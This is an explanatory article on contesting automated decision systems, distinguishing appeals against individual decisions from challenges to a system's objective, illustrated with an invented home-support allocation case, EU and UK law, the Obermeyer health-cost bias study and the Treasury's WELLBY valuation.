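# Contesting what an algorithm aims at and contesting its individual decisions

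## What is the difference between contesting a decision and contesting an objective?

Public bodies and companies use automated decision systems to help decide who receives a loan, a job interview, a welfare payment or a place in a care programme. These systems turn recorded facts about a person into a score or category, then either make the decision or advise an official who does. People who lose out can object in two ways. In a decision appeal, they argue that the system got their case wrong and ask for a different outcome. In an objective challenge, they accept that the system handled their case as its designers intended, but dispute that intention and demand a change to what the system optimises in everyone's case.

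Researchers use the term contestability for disputes over both decisions and objectives. In its broad sense, it means how far affected people can dispute a system and get an answer that may change it. European data protection law gives people a right to contest certain fully automated decisions. Australia's 2019 draft AI ethics framework made contestability a separate principle and referred to challenging "the use or output of the algorithm". *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) analysed 65 public submissions on that draft and found that many respondents wanted broader rights, including a right to dispute an algorithm's design, its training data, its decision rules and its effects on whole groups. One respondent, Deakin University, thought that challenging the design might require new institutions.

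Amsterdam's parking fines show that a process for appealing decisions can leave no room to contest the objective behind them. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes how camera cars read number plates and check them against a national parking register. If the driver has not paid within five minutes, a human inspector looks at four photographs before the city issues a fine. The owner then has six weeks to appeal on a website that shows the photographs. A driver can win the appeal if the software misread the plate, but a driver who objects to the purposes of paid parking, which include fewer cars and cleaner air, has nothing useful to submit.

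### How a decision system is built

Suppose a city has 100 home-support places for older residents, each providing a regular visitor and help around the house, and 600 people apply. The city ranks applicants by how much it expects a place to raise their life satisfaction, which surveys measure by asking people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. The example is invented because few systems yet directly optimise an official wellbeing indicator (a statistic used to measure how well people's lives go), but the city's system has the same parts as real ones in lending or health care.

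The city's aim, the good it wants to bring about, is the wellbeing of older residents. Officials cannot observe wellbeing directly, so they choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Here the proxy is the life-satisfaction score. In an example from *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023), lenders want to know who is creditworthy, so they predict who will miss a payment. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), which draws on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, argues that such choices take discretion and are rarely self-evident, and that different choices can raise very different ethical concerns.

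Besides a proxy, the city must choose a time horizon, weights and constraints. It decides to measure satisfaction twelve months after support begins, to give a one-point gain the same weight whoever receives it, and to limit support to 100 places, for residents only. Together with the proxy, these choices make up the objective, which is what the system maximises and within what limits. If the city also wanted fewer hospital admissions, it would have to decide how many points of satisfaction one avoided admission is worth. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) notes that combining several desired targets brings complications of its own.

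The input data are each applicant's age, diagnoses, living arrangements, income and earlier survey answers. Using the records of past applicants, a model estimates each new applicant's life satisfaction in a year with a place and without one. Her score is the first estimate minus the second. For decisions of this kind, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) uses Y(1) for the outcome with support, Y(0) for the outcome without it, and X for the recorded facts about a person. In this notation, the score estimates E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the average gain among people who share those facts. The hundredth-highest score becomes the threshold, and the city gives a place to everyone at or above it.

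Marta is 83 and lives alone. The model predicts that in a year she will have a score of 3.0 without support and 3.4 with it, a gain of 0.4. Henrik would go from 5.9 to 7.0, a gain of 1.1. The threshold this year is 0.6, so a correctly working system gives Henrik a place and sends Marta a letter of refusal, although her life is going much worse than his.

### What a refused applicant could dispute

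Marta has at least seven different complaints open to her.

| What Marta disputes | Her complaint | What changes if she wins |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | "Your file says my daughter lives with me. She moved out in March." | The city corrects the file and scores her again |
| The application of a rule | "Your guidance says to count both my diagnoses. The clerk entered one." | The city reruns her case under the existing rules |
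| An input variable | "You marked me down for my postcode." | Her own score, or the variables used for everyone |
| The proxy | "A number from 0 to 10 misses most of how my life is going." | The measure, and with it the whole ranking |
| The trade-offs | "Half a point means more to someone at 3 than to someone at 6." | The weights, and with them the whole ranking |
| The aim | "Home support exists so that people can live with dignity, satisfied or not." | The purpose of the scheme |
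| The use of an algorithm | "Somebody should meet me before deciding this." | Whether the city uses the system at all |

The complaints about a fact and about the application of a rule are decision appeals. They take the objective as given and challenge how the city applied it to Marta. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define such appeals precisely by distinguishing three versions of a decision. The first is the decision an institution would make if it could see the hidden property it cares about, such as whether a borrower will repay. The second follows from the true probability of repayment, given accurate facts and the institution's chosen threshold. The third is the decision the institution actually makes, using an estimated probability and whatever facts are in its file. An applicant has grounds for reversal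 when the third differs from either of the others. She can show that a recorded fact is wrong, produce evidence that the model did not use and that would have overturned the result, or show that other models, equally supported by the data, would have produced a decision in her favour.

Marta's position is harder than a borrower's in one respect. A bank that grants a loan eventually learns whether the borrower repaid, but the city will see Marta's life only with support or only without it, so neither side can check how much support would help her. She therefore cannot show directly that she deserved a higher score, though she can challenge the inputs to the estimate or argue that the average for people like her is a poor guide to her own case.

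A complaint about an input variable can be either an appeal or a challenge to the objective. It is an appeal if the city could grant the request in full while still maximising the same thing within the same limits. If the city's rules already forbid the use of postcodes, Marta is asking it to follow its rules, so her complaint is an appeal even though the repair may alter many other scores. If the rules allow postcodes and she wants them banned, she is asking for a new constraint, which would change the objective. The Dutch childcare benefits system treated dual and foreign nationality as risk factors. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, a study of 43 real disputes, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) class the objection to this as a challenge to the system's design.

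By that test, the complaints about the proxy, the trade-offs and the aim are objective challenges. The complaint that 100 places are too few, which is not in the table, is also an objective challenge. Liu and colleagues observe that institutions often use prediction to ration scarce resources when increasing the supply might serve their policy goals better. The demand for a human decision fits neither category, because a social worker could pursue the same objective by other means. Pi and colleagues record disputes over school grading, public surveillance and military applications in which challengers considered the use of AI inappropriate however well it performed.

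### "The proxy fails your aim" and "your aim is wrong"

Two kinds of challenge to an objective are easy to confuse because people make them in the same words. Suppose Marta writes that life satisfaction is the wrong thing to measure. She may mean that people of her generation answer "seven" whatever happens to them, so the survey misses changes in their wellbeing. In that case she shares the city's aim, and a better questionnaire would satisfy her. Or she may mean that the city owes support to people who cannot wash or cook unaided, however satisfied they are. Neither a better questionnaire nor a study of the survey's accuracy would address that objection.

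Evidence can do much to settle a dispute over a proxy. In the best-known example, American health care providers and insurers used predicted medical costs to find the patients who most needed extra care. Coston (2026) recounts in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that the algorithm systematically underestimated the needs of Black patients. To detect welfare fraud, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used any inaccuracy in a claim as its proxy, including honest mistakes.

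Coston proposes a statistical test for one version of this complaint, that a system is really predicting something it should not. The tester names one or more outcomes that the system may legitimately predict, and one that it may not, such as race. The tester then adjusts the system's scores to each outcome separately, so that differences in how common the outcomes are do not distort the comparison, and measures how badly the scores predict each one. The system passes only if the data show that it predicts the forbidden outcome worse than every legitimate one. A university admissions algorithm passed the test for gender but not for race. Failure is inconclusive, because a valid system may also fail. Coston still treats it as a reason to reconsider how the problem was formulated and whether the task suits prediction at all, which is a larger remedy than any appeal provides.

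Challenging the aim requires different arguments. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a school that fails students for using generative AI in exams. A student can argue that she did not use it, or that using it deserves no penalty. They set the second kind of argument aside because they expect most disputes to end in negotiation rather than reach a court, and in negotiation an applicant does best by holding the institution to principles it already accepts. Someone who challenges a proxy can still do this by citing the city's stated aim, but someone who challenges the aim itself has to persuade the city, or its voters, to want something else.

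How someone can contest a trade-off depends on what the city has promised. If it announced that home support would go first to those in greatest need, equal weights contradict that announcement, and Marta can say so. If it promised the largest total gain, equal weights are what that promise requires, and she has to argue that the promise was wrong. The choice of weights determines the outcome in her case. If the city counted gains three times for anyone below 5 on the scale, her 0.4 would become 1.2 and put her ahead of Henrik.

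Liu and colleagues describe the same conflict in general terms. An institution can rank people by how badly off they would be without help, or by how much help would change their outcome, and the two rankings can diverge. Institutions often use one of these rankings without anybody having discussed the choice, and Liu and colleagues argue that they should state it openly so that people can deliberate about it. Researchers can measure what is lost under each choice. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) studied a charity's cash transfers in Kenya and found that giving solely to the most deprived was unattractive by standard welfare criteria unless the planner had extremely redistributive preferences. This is a strong result against ranking by need alone, at least for cash in that setting. The planner must still decide how redistributive to be, and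 Marta disagrees with the city about that decision.

### Narrow and broad meanings of contestability

Authors disagree over how many of Marta's complaints the word "contestability" should cover. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) begins by distinguishing three purposes that an explanation of an algorithm can serve.

Justification concerns the use of the model as a whole, for everyone it might affect, including whether the model is reliable, fair and legitimate. Marta would want to know why the city ranks people by life satisfaction. Recourse is advice on what a person can change to get a better decision next time, with the rule taken as given. A rejected job applicant might learn that one more internship would have earned her an interview. Contestability, in Huang and Grote's sense, means giving a person information she can use as grounds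 for demanding that the institution revoke a single past decision. The information only has to show a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review.

Recourse is cooperative, since the applicant accepts the decision as sound, whereas contesting is adversarial. A person seeking recourse needs to know about things she can change, such as her work experience, while the grounds for contesting a decision are often things she can't change, such as her race or age.

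In this scheme, objections to an objective belong under justification. Huang and Grote put the health-cost case there, as an example of a measured target diverging from what its designers cared about. Contestability requires the affected person to find the error, whereas justification requires developers and authorities to show that the model is reliable. Experts produce the assurance, and the public is entitled to receive it. This relieves Marta of a statistical task she could not perform, but it treats her mainly as a recipient of reasons and leaves open how she could reply if she found them poor.

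*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) defines a contestable system far more broadly, as one that is "open and responsive to human intervention" throughout its life, from early design to daily operation. The paper calls for people to be able to scrutinise the system "globally" as well as its decisions "locally", and for broad debate over the values that designers build in. All seven of Marta's complaints fit this definition, and she could raise several before the city has scored any applicants.

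Huang and Grote discuss that definition but prefer their own narrower one, because the information needed to justify a model for a whole population may be very different from what one person needs to fight one decision. This is a good reason for anyone designing a refusal letter. But the narrow definition is a risky standard for judging institutions, because a city could answer every appeal promptly, never reopen its objective, and truthfully call its system contestable. Interviews with 14 experts on AI regulation and design support this concern. *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) reports the view that individual challenges cannot empower citizens when the policy inside the system is itself at fault. The interviewees saw more promise in collective action, and in explanations that justify a system instead of merely describing how it works.

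Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, summarise work that also classifies disputes by who contests (developers, users, the people affected or third parties acting for them) and when (during development, while a decision is being made or after it takes effect). Pi and colleagues found that a case often begins with one concrete harm, such as an unfair decision, and then widens to the design of the system and the practices of the institution behind it. They chose well-documented, high-impact cases, so their sample would include few complaints that ended quietly with a corrected file.

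## What can an appeal against one decision put right, and what does it leave untouched?

After the city refuses Marta a place, she can use rights that several legal systems attach to automated decisions. In this example, she lives in the European Union, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Contesting the refusal has four stages: she learns that a computer made the decision, she obtains an explanation, a person reviews the case, and that person confirms or changes the decision.

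### From the refusal letter to the remedy

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Organisations may take such decisions only when a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. Where the basis is a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires the organisation to give the person the right to obtain human intervention, "to express his or her point of view and to contest the decision". A borrower whose bank turns her down by computer can rely on this provision directly. A city usually acts under a law instead, and that law must supply the safeguards, so Marta would have to look for her appeal rights in the statute behind home support.

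The word "solely" used to leave a loophole. A credit agency could say it only calculated scores, and the bank could say its staff made the decisions. The EU Court of Justice closed much of this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. Freiesleben and colleagues read the ruling as defining "decision" broadly in credit scoring. Marta has a similar argument if an official in her city approves whatever the ranking shows, but probably not if the official visits applicants and sometimes departs from the ranking.

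The organisation must tell people that it uses automated decision-making and give them meaningful information about the logic involved. The same court explained what that requires in a February 2025 ruling about the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn personal data into that result. A complex formula or a technical account of every step is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the material to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The court also suggested that a company might meet its duty by telling people how far different data about them would have changed the result.

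The GDPR sets a one-month deadline for the review, which the organisation can extend by two months. Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, the reviewer needs the authority and ability to change the decision and should assess all the relevant data. Much else is unsettled, including what evidence should be enough and which side has to prove its case. Freiesleben and colleagues quote a description of the right to contest as "barely articulated". A reviewer who finds a mistake can correct the file, run the case again or replace the decision. Someone who is still dissatisfied can complain to a data protection authority, go to court and claim compensation for damage.

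Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which a human has the last word. It applies to high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. The affected person can ask the organisation using the system what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Article 86 itself does not include a right to have the decision reviewed.

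It is uncertain whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed the main rules for these high-risk uses until 2 December 2027 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). They did not amend Article 86, and *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, notes that duties the amendment does not mention keep their original dates. On a plain reading, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponed rules include the ones that determine which systems count as high-risk, so an organisation could argue that the right covers no systems before December 2027. Systems already running by then come under the Act only if their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030.

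A companion proposal, not yet law, would amend the GDPR itself. The European Commission published both proposals in November 2025 under the name "digital omnibus". The member states agreed their negotiating position on the GDPR changes in October 2026, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament should settle its own in February. Under the Commission's draft, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, but people would keep the right to contest it. The draft would also let organisations refuse abusive requests for personal data or charge for them, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*.

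Britain has already loosened its version. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations there to make significant automated decisions on a wider range of legal grounds. A decision counts as automated if no human had a meaningful part in it. Organisations must still tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for health data and other sensitive information, and these limits would affect any ranking that uses Marta's diagnoses.

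Up to 2021, American policymakers' proposals for regulating algorithms mostly passed over individual appeals and favoured duties covering whole systems, such as impact assessments and audits. There were exceptions in older consumer law, which lets cardholders dispute charges on their bills, and European law combines individual rights with duties to assess whole systems. Whether the law emphasises appeals or system-wide duties affects which faults come to light. An auditor can compare a proxy with its aim across thousands of people, which an official reviewing Marta's file has no reason to do. But Marta is not a party to an audit and cannot make the auditor examine her complaint, while an appeal entitles her to an answer about her own case.

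### What "you would have been accepted if..." reveals

The court in the Dun & Bradstreet case suggested what is known as a counterfactual explanation. It describes a change in the recorded facts that would have changed the result. For example, a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned $5,000 more. Software usually finds one by searching for the smallest change that reverses the decision. This takes little computation, requires no access to the model's inner workings and produces a sentence that almost anybody can understand. Huang and Grote examined whether such explanations also help people contest decisions, and were mostly pessimistic.

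Counterfactuals help most when a decision depended on something it should not have. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough on its own to demand a review. Often the applicant needs more. Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs with employers whose algorithm used personality test results. To support his complaint of discrimination, he had to show that a better result would have earned him an interview, that his illness had lowered his result, and that the illness had little bearing on the work. Even a clear counterfactual concerns only one person, so it doesn't establish that the model disadvantages a whole group. Nor do good average results for a group rule out discrimination against one member.

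Errors in the file are harder to find when a person is told only what would have changed the decision. In an example from Huang and Grote, a bank rejects Aisha's mortgage application because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. If the bank told her that a debt-to-income ratio below a certain figure would have brought approval, she could work out that hers was already lower and spot the mistake. But the bank might instead tell her what change in her savings or job would have brought approval. Showing her the file and asking her to check it would let her find the error whichever explanation the bank gave.

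People can also argue that a generally sound pattern does not hold for them. For example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the counterfactual explanation is that he is a vegan. The pattern is reasonable because vegan diets often contain little iron, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The explanation gives him a good argument that the model is wrong about him, but to recognise this he has to know about iron in vegan diets, anaemia, fatigue and his own disorder.

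The difficulty in all three examples is that many counterfactuals are true at once. A rejected applicant might have succeeded with another year's experience, a better test result or a different skin colour. An employer who has to disclose only one of these will prefer to mention the experience. The applicant cannot simply ask for a full list of the suspicious ones either, because the employer would have to check every combination of forbidden characteristics. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if she were a white man. Two forbidden characteristics therefore require three checks, and ten would require 1,023 even if each could take only one alternative value.

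Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with a case worker to help choose them. The number is limited because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. A case worker who knew Behm's medical history might have suggested asking about the personality test. The proposal would make explanations far more useful for appeals, but it would remove much of their original attraction, which was their low cost.

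Freiesleben and colleagues are even more sceptical. Suppose the city tells Marta, who is 83, that she would have received a place at 82. One year should hardly matter, so something seems to be wrong. But the mistake may lie in how the model treats people of 82, who perhaps ought to be refused as well. The explanation reveals an error in her case or a similar one, but doesn't show that her own result is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this holds in general, even if the person is right that similar people deserve similar decisions. They reach comparable conclusions for two other common types of explanation. One estimates whether each recorded fact pushed the prediction up or down, and might reveal, oddly, that asking for a bigger loan improved an applicant's chances. The other identifies a set of facts that was practically sufficient for the result.

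The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because they set different standards of proof. Huang and Grote ask whether an explanation justifies reviewing a decision, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether it justifies reversing one. Freiesleben and colleagues also leave out discrimination, where counterfactuals work best. Together, the papers suggest that an explanation like "you would have been accepted if..." can be enough to get a decision reviewed but will seldom be enough to get it reversed.

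Freiesleben and colleagues think several kinds of evidence could win an appeal, the least familiar being disagreement between equally good models. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, so one procedure can produce many models that perform about equally well. Suppose the city trains 100 of them and 30 would give Marta a place. If the facts on file justify a place, 70 models are wrong about her, and if they don't, 30 are wrong. Either way, the procedure had at least a 30 per cent chance of producing a model that misjudges her. Freiesleben and colleagues want institutions to report this figure to each person, let people test the model with corrected facts and accept additional evidence. They argue that the GDPR can already support these demands, though no court has yet gone that far. They also concede that the work could be costly and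 might expose trade secrets.

Better explanations can reveal a disputed objective. Suppose the city told Marta that she would have received a place if her last survey answer had been 6 instead of 3. She would learn that, among people who share her other circumstances, the ranking favours those who are already fairly content. She could use this to campaign for different weights, but it would not help her appeal, because the city set out to rank people by expected gain and has done so.

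### The objective is the standard that the appeal applies

To find an error, a reviewer has to compare the decision with the decision that the institution should have made. In an ordinary appeal, the objective determines what that decision is. Written in symbols, the distinction that Freiesleben and colleagues draw between correct and actual decisions makes this visible. Let Y = 1 mean that a borrower will repay, let x stand for the accurate facts about her, and let p(x) be the true probability of repayment given those facts. The bank lends if that probability is above a threshold τ. The correct decision on those facts is therefore:

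lend if p(x) > τ

With only an estimate, p̂, and the facts in its file, x̃, what the bank actually does is:

lend if p̂(x̃) > τ

A borrower can appeal over a gap between the two rules, or with new evidence about Y itself. But if she thinks the bank should consider how much good a loan would do her, she wants a different Y. If she thinks it turns away too many people who would have repaid, she wants a lower τ. Comparing the two rules can't address either complaint, because both use the Y and τ that the bank chose, a limit Freiesleben and colleagues accept.

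The same reasoning applies to Marta. Suppose her file is accurate, the model is as good as any model could be, and a place really would raise her life satisfaction by only 0.4 points. A conscientious reviewer would have to confirm the refusal. She may be right to object that half a point means more to someone at 3 than to someone at 6, but that is not evidence that the city miscalculated. More accurate data and a better model would give her fewer grounds for appeal and leave her objection to the weights as strong as before.

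Some appeals go further. If the statute lets officials make exceptions for hardship, a reviewer may give Marta a place regardless of her score. She would then have won on a standard other than life satisfaction, but the city would rank the next 600 applicants the same way. An applicant may also invoke a legal limit that the city has overlooked, such as a ban on discrimination, and the city may then have to change the system for everyone. Courts can sometimes review a whole system in this way, but they test whether it is lawful, and a lawful objective can still give too little weight to people like Marta.

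### One person in, another person out

When an institution has a fixed number of places, even a successful appeal has a narrow effect. Suppose Marta proves that her daughter moved out in March, and the correction raises Marta's score from 0.4 to 0.7. She now ranks above Ingrid, who held the hundredth and last place with a score of 0.6, so Marta gets a place and Ingrid falls to 101st. The city still supports 100 people and refuses 500. By its own measure it has done slightly better, because the expected gain from that place has risen from 0.6 to 0.7. If corrections moved forty refused applicants into the top hundred, they would also push forty others out.

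A smaller version of the scheme, with two places and four applicants, shows how this differs from changing the objective. The last column uses the original files but gives triple weight to gains for anyone who would be below 5 without support.

| Applicant | Expected satisfaction without and with support | Score on the original files | Score after Marta's appeal | Score under the new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
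| Henrik | 5.9 and 7.0 | 1.1 (place) | 1.1 (place) | 1.1 |
| Ingrid | 6.2 and 6.8 | 0.6 (place) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Jonas | 2.8 and 3.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 (place) |
| Marta | 3.0 and 3.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 (place) | 1.2 (place) |

Marta's appeal gives her Ingrid's place but does nothing for Jonas, whose life is going worse than anyone's. He has nothing to appeal against because his file contains no mistake. The new weights would give him a place without any correction to his record, but Henrik would lose his place, even though he would benefit most from support. Changing the objective, like an appeal, means that someone loses a place, but a different rule determines who.

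A real city might hesitate to withdraw support from Ingrid after it has begun. It could instead offer Marta the next vacant place, but then someone further down the list would lose that place and probably never hear about it. Or it could create a 101st place, but that would relax one of the limits in its objective, and the other refused applicants could reasonably ask why it had done so only for her.

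Some decisions can be corrected without taking anything from someone else. A bank that reverses a mistaken refusal can usually make one more loan without cancelling another, and a city that withdraws a wrongful parking fine doesn't have to fine someone else. These corrections leave the bank's threshold and the purposes of paid parking unchanged. But in home support, and in other schemes that ration something scarce, the person who loses out when a decision is corrected may be someone who never thought to check her file.

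### An accurate prediction of the wrong thing

Appeals can leave even a large fault untouched, as with the health care algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). The algorithm selected candidates for a care programme that offered dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The researchers obtained records from one large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015, covering 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white. For each patient they had the algorithm's score, the cost of care in the following year, and diagnoses and test results that let them judge the patient's health independently.

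The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict what each patient would cost in the next year. Patients with scores in the top 3 per cent automatically qualified for the programme, and the hospital asked doctors to consider those in the top 45 per cent. Judged by its own target, the algorithm worked about equally well for both groups, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the automatic cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

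The cause was the use of spending as a proxy. Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. The algorithm accurately predicted low spending for some sick people because the health system had spent too little on them.

To measure the effect on access, the researchers kept the number of places fixed and replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until no such swaps remained. The Black share of the patients who automatically qualified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers also trained new models on the same kind of data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted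 the number of active chronic illnesses.

If a Black patient just below the cut-off had appealed, a reviewer checking the decision against the algorithm's objective would have found no mistake. Her insurance claims were correctly recorded, and the model had estimated her future costs about as well as anyone could. From a counterfactual explanation, she would have learned that she would have qualified if her past care had been more expensive, which she might have found outrageous, with good reason. She would also have had trouble starting an appeal, because the algorithm screened patients without waiting for them to apply, and those it passed over received no refusal letter.

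The fault could still be corrected once somebody had measured it. The researchers approached the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than white patients. A revised version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Reversing a single decision could not have achieved this, because the correction required a comparison across patients, a measure of illness separate from cost and a manufacturer willing to change the target.

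Marta's complaint about weights has no equivalent of the chronic illness count, because she and the city disagree over whose gains should matter most.

### Could many appeals expose a bad objective?

Many appeals together can reveal a fault that no single case shows, but only if the institution records the right things, somebody looks at the records together, and somebody with the power to change the objective responds. If sick patients or unhappy pensioners keep losing, for example, their appeals may pile up until the institution notices. The disputes that Pi and colleagues studied often widened in this way, from one harm to the system's design.

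Ordinary appeal statistics can be misleading, because no appeal would succeed against a system that pursued a bad objective without error. Suppose that 60 of the city's 500 refused applicants appeal, and six win because of mistakes in their files. The city reports that 90 per cent of its contested decisions were correct. But suppose 40 of the 54 unsuccessful appellants wrote, in some form, that people better off than they were had received places. Their letters are the best evidence of a dispute over the objective, yet the statistics record each one only as a decision that the reviewer upheld.

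To learn anything about the objective, the city would have to record what appellants complained of as well as whether they won, including complaints about the weights, which the reviewer had no power to act on. It would also need each person's score, the threshold at the time and the version of the model that produced the score. Most importantly, it would need evidence about people's lives other than the proxy. If the city collects only life-satisfaction scores, it can't discover that the scores miss what home support does for people. A nurse's assessment of whether applicants can wash, cook and leave the house would give the city something to compare the scores with.

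Appeals alone would still be a poor sample, because people who appeal have to understand the letter, believe that objecting is worthwhile, and have the time and health to do it. The people a wellbeing survey serves worst may include some who answer "seven" whatever happens and are just as reluctant to complain to the council. Some people have no appeal at all, as was true of patients waiting for a liver transplant in Britain. Obermeyer and colleagues could find the bias because they had records for everyone the algorithm scored, including those it selected and those who never objected. Marta's city would likewise need to compare all 600 applicants, using the appeals for ideas about what to compare.

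Each appellant has a right to her own file but not to her neighbours', so people who want to pool their records can request their data separately and combine the answers. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, notes that Uber drivers have used data access requests to defend their rights as workers. The proposed changes to the GDPR could make such efforts harder. An organisation that received hundreds of coordinated requests might well call them abusive, and regulators and courts would then have to decide whether it was right. According to a European Trade Union Institute study that Turki cites, the proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

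A public body or an adviser could do the pooling instead. Under the amended AI Act, national authorities that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation about AI systems through the market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act. This could help an equality body investigate a proxy, but the power covers only documents that the Act requires, and it does not oblige a city to keep a register of complaints about its aims. The case workers whom Huang and Grote propose would be well placed to notice when clients with accurate files kept losing for the same reason. But their proposed job is to help with individual decisions, so they would also need time and permission to report patterns.

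Finally, the findings have to reach somebody who can act on them. The official who hears Marta's appeal can change her result, but the council, or the legislature that wrote the scheme, controls the weights and the number of places. Unless a rule obliges them to reconsider the objective after a certain number of similar complaints, they can read the report and do nothing. They may even have a good reason. If the records show that most refused applicants were below 4 on the scale, the council may answer that it chose the largest total gain knowing who would lose. Forty letters like Marta's could prove that others object too, but the council would still have to decide whether to give their writers more weight.

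## What could a citizen dispute in a wellbeing objective?

People who write to the council as Marta did may all complain about "the wellbeing score" but dispute different parts of it, from the survey question to how the city adds up the answers. The British government's method for including wellbeing in spending decisions is a useful guide to these disputes because the Treasury has published the assumptions behind it.

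### The WELLBY and its price

British government departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), a manual for comparing proposals, when they plan significant public spending. It describes the wellbeing year, or WELLBY, which is a one-point change in life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, for one person for one year. If home support raised Henrik's satisfaction by 1.1 points for a full year, it would produce 1.1 WELLBYs. Officials use WELLBYs to compare whole programmes and Marta's city ranks individual applicants, but both add up points of satisfaction.

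The unit also has a price, so that officials can compare wellbeing with other costs and benefits. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The lower figure comes from health policy, where the Treasury valued a year of life in full health at £70,158. The guidance assumes that healthy people score about 8 and that a score of 1 is as bad as being dead, so a healthy year is worth seven points, at about £10,000 each. For the upper figure, the guidance divides average earnings of £30,673 by 1.96, an estimate of how strongly satisfaction responds to income, to get £15,649. The £13,000 value is the midpoint of the two rounded figures.

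A citizen could dispute either calculation. A small British study put the score at which people become indifferent between living and dying at about 2. Using 2 instead of 1 would raise the lower figure to about £11,700. The upper figure could change far more. In *A Happy Choice*, Frijters, Clark and colleagues (2019) argue for making wellbeing the goal of government, but they note that British surveys that follow people over time typically show a much weaker response to income, between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, the Treasury's formula would price a WELLBY at about £153,000. Studies of lottery wins and financial shocks find larger effects of income, and Frijters and colleagues call the disagreement an unsolved puzzle.

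The price put on a WELLBY matters when wellbeing competes with something else, such as faster train journeys, but not when choosing between two equally expensive programmes that both produce only WELLBYs.

The 2026 Green Book still refers officials to the 2021 guidance for the latest value, and under that guidance they must adjust it for inflation and economic growth themselves. *Social impact made simpler* (2024), by State of Life, a consultancy that measures social impact, gives an inflation-adjusted figure of £15,300. In June 2026 an MP asked the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, whether she planned to update the guidance. She offered a meeting with a minister but made no commitment (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

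### Which theory, and which question?

Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is. Some hold that it consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering. Others hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person living it is satisfied with it. A third view is that certain goods, such as health, friendship and knowledge, improve a life whether or not the person enjoys them. The capability approach, associated with the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, focuses on what people are really able to do and be, such as moving about freely or taking part in their community.

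British official statistics include measures that fit each of these views. The Office for National Statistics asks people how satisfied they are with their lives, how worthwhile they find the things they do, and how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday. It also tracks ten areas of life, including health, relationships and personal finances. The WELLBY uses only the question about satisfaction, and the Treasury recommends no standard way of pricing answers to the other three. A programme that left Marta's satisfaction at 3 but made her far less anxious would therefore produce no WELLBYs.

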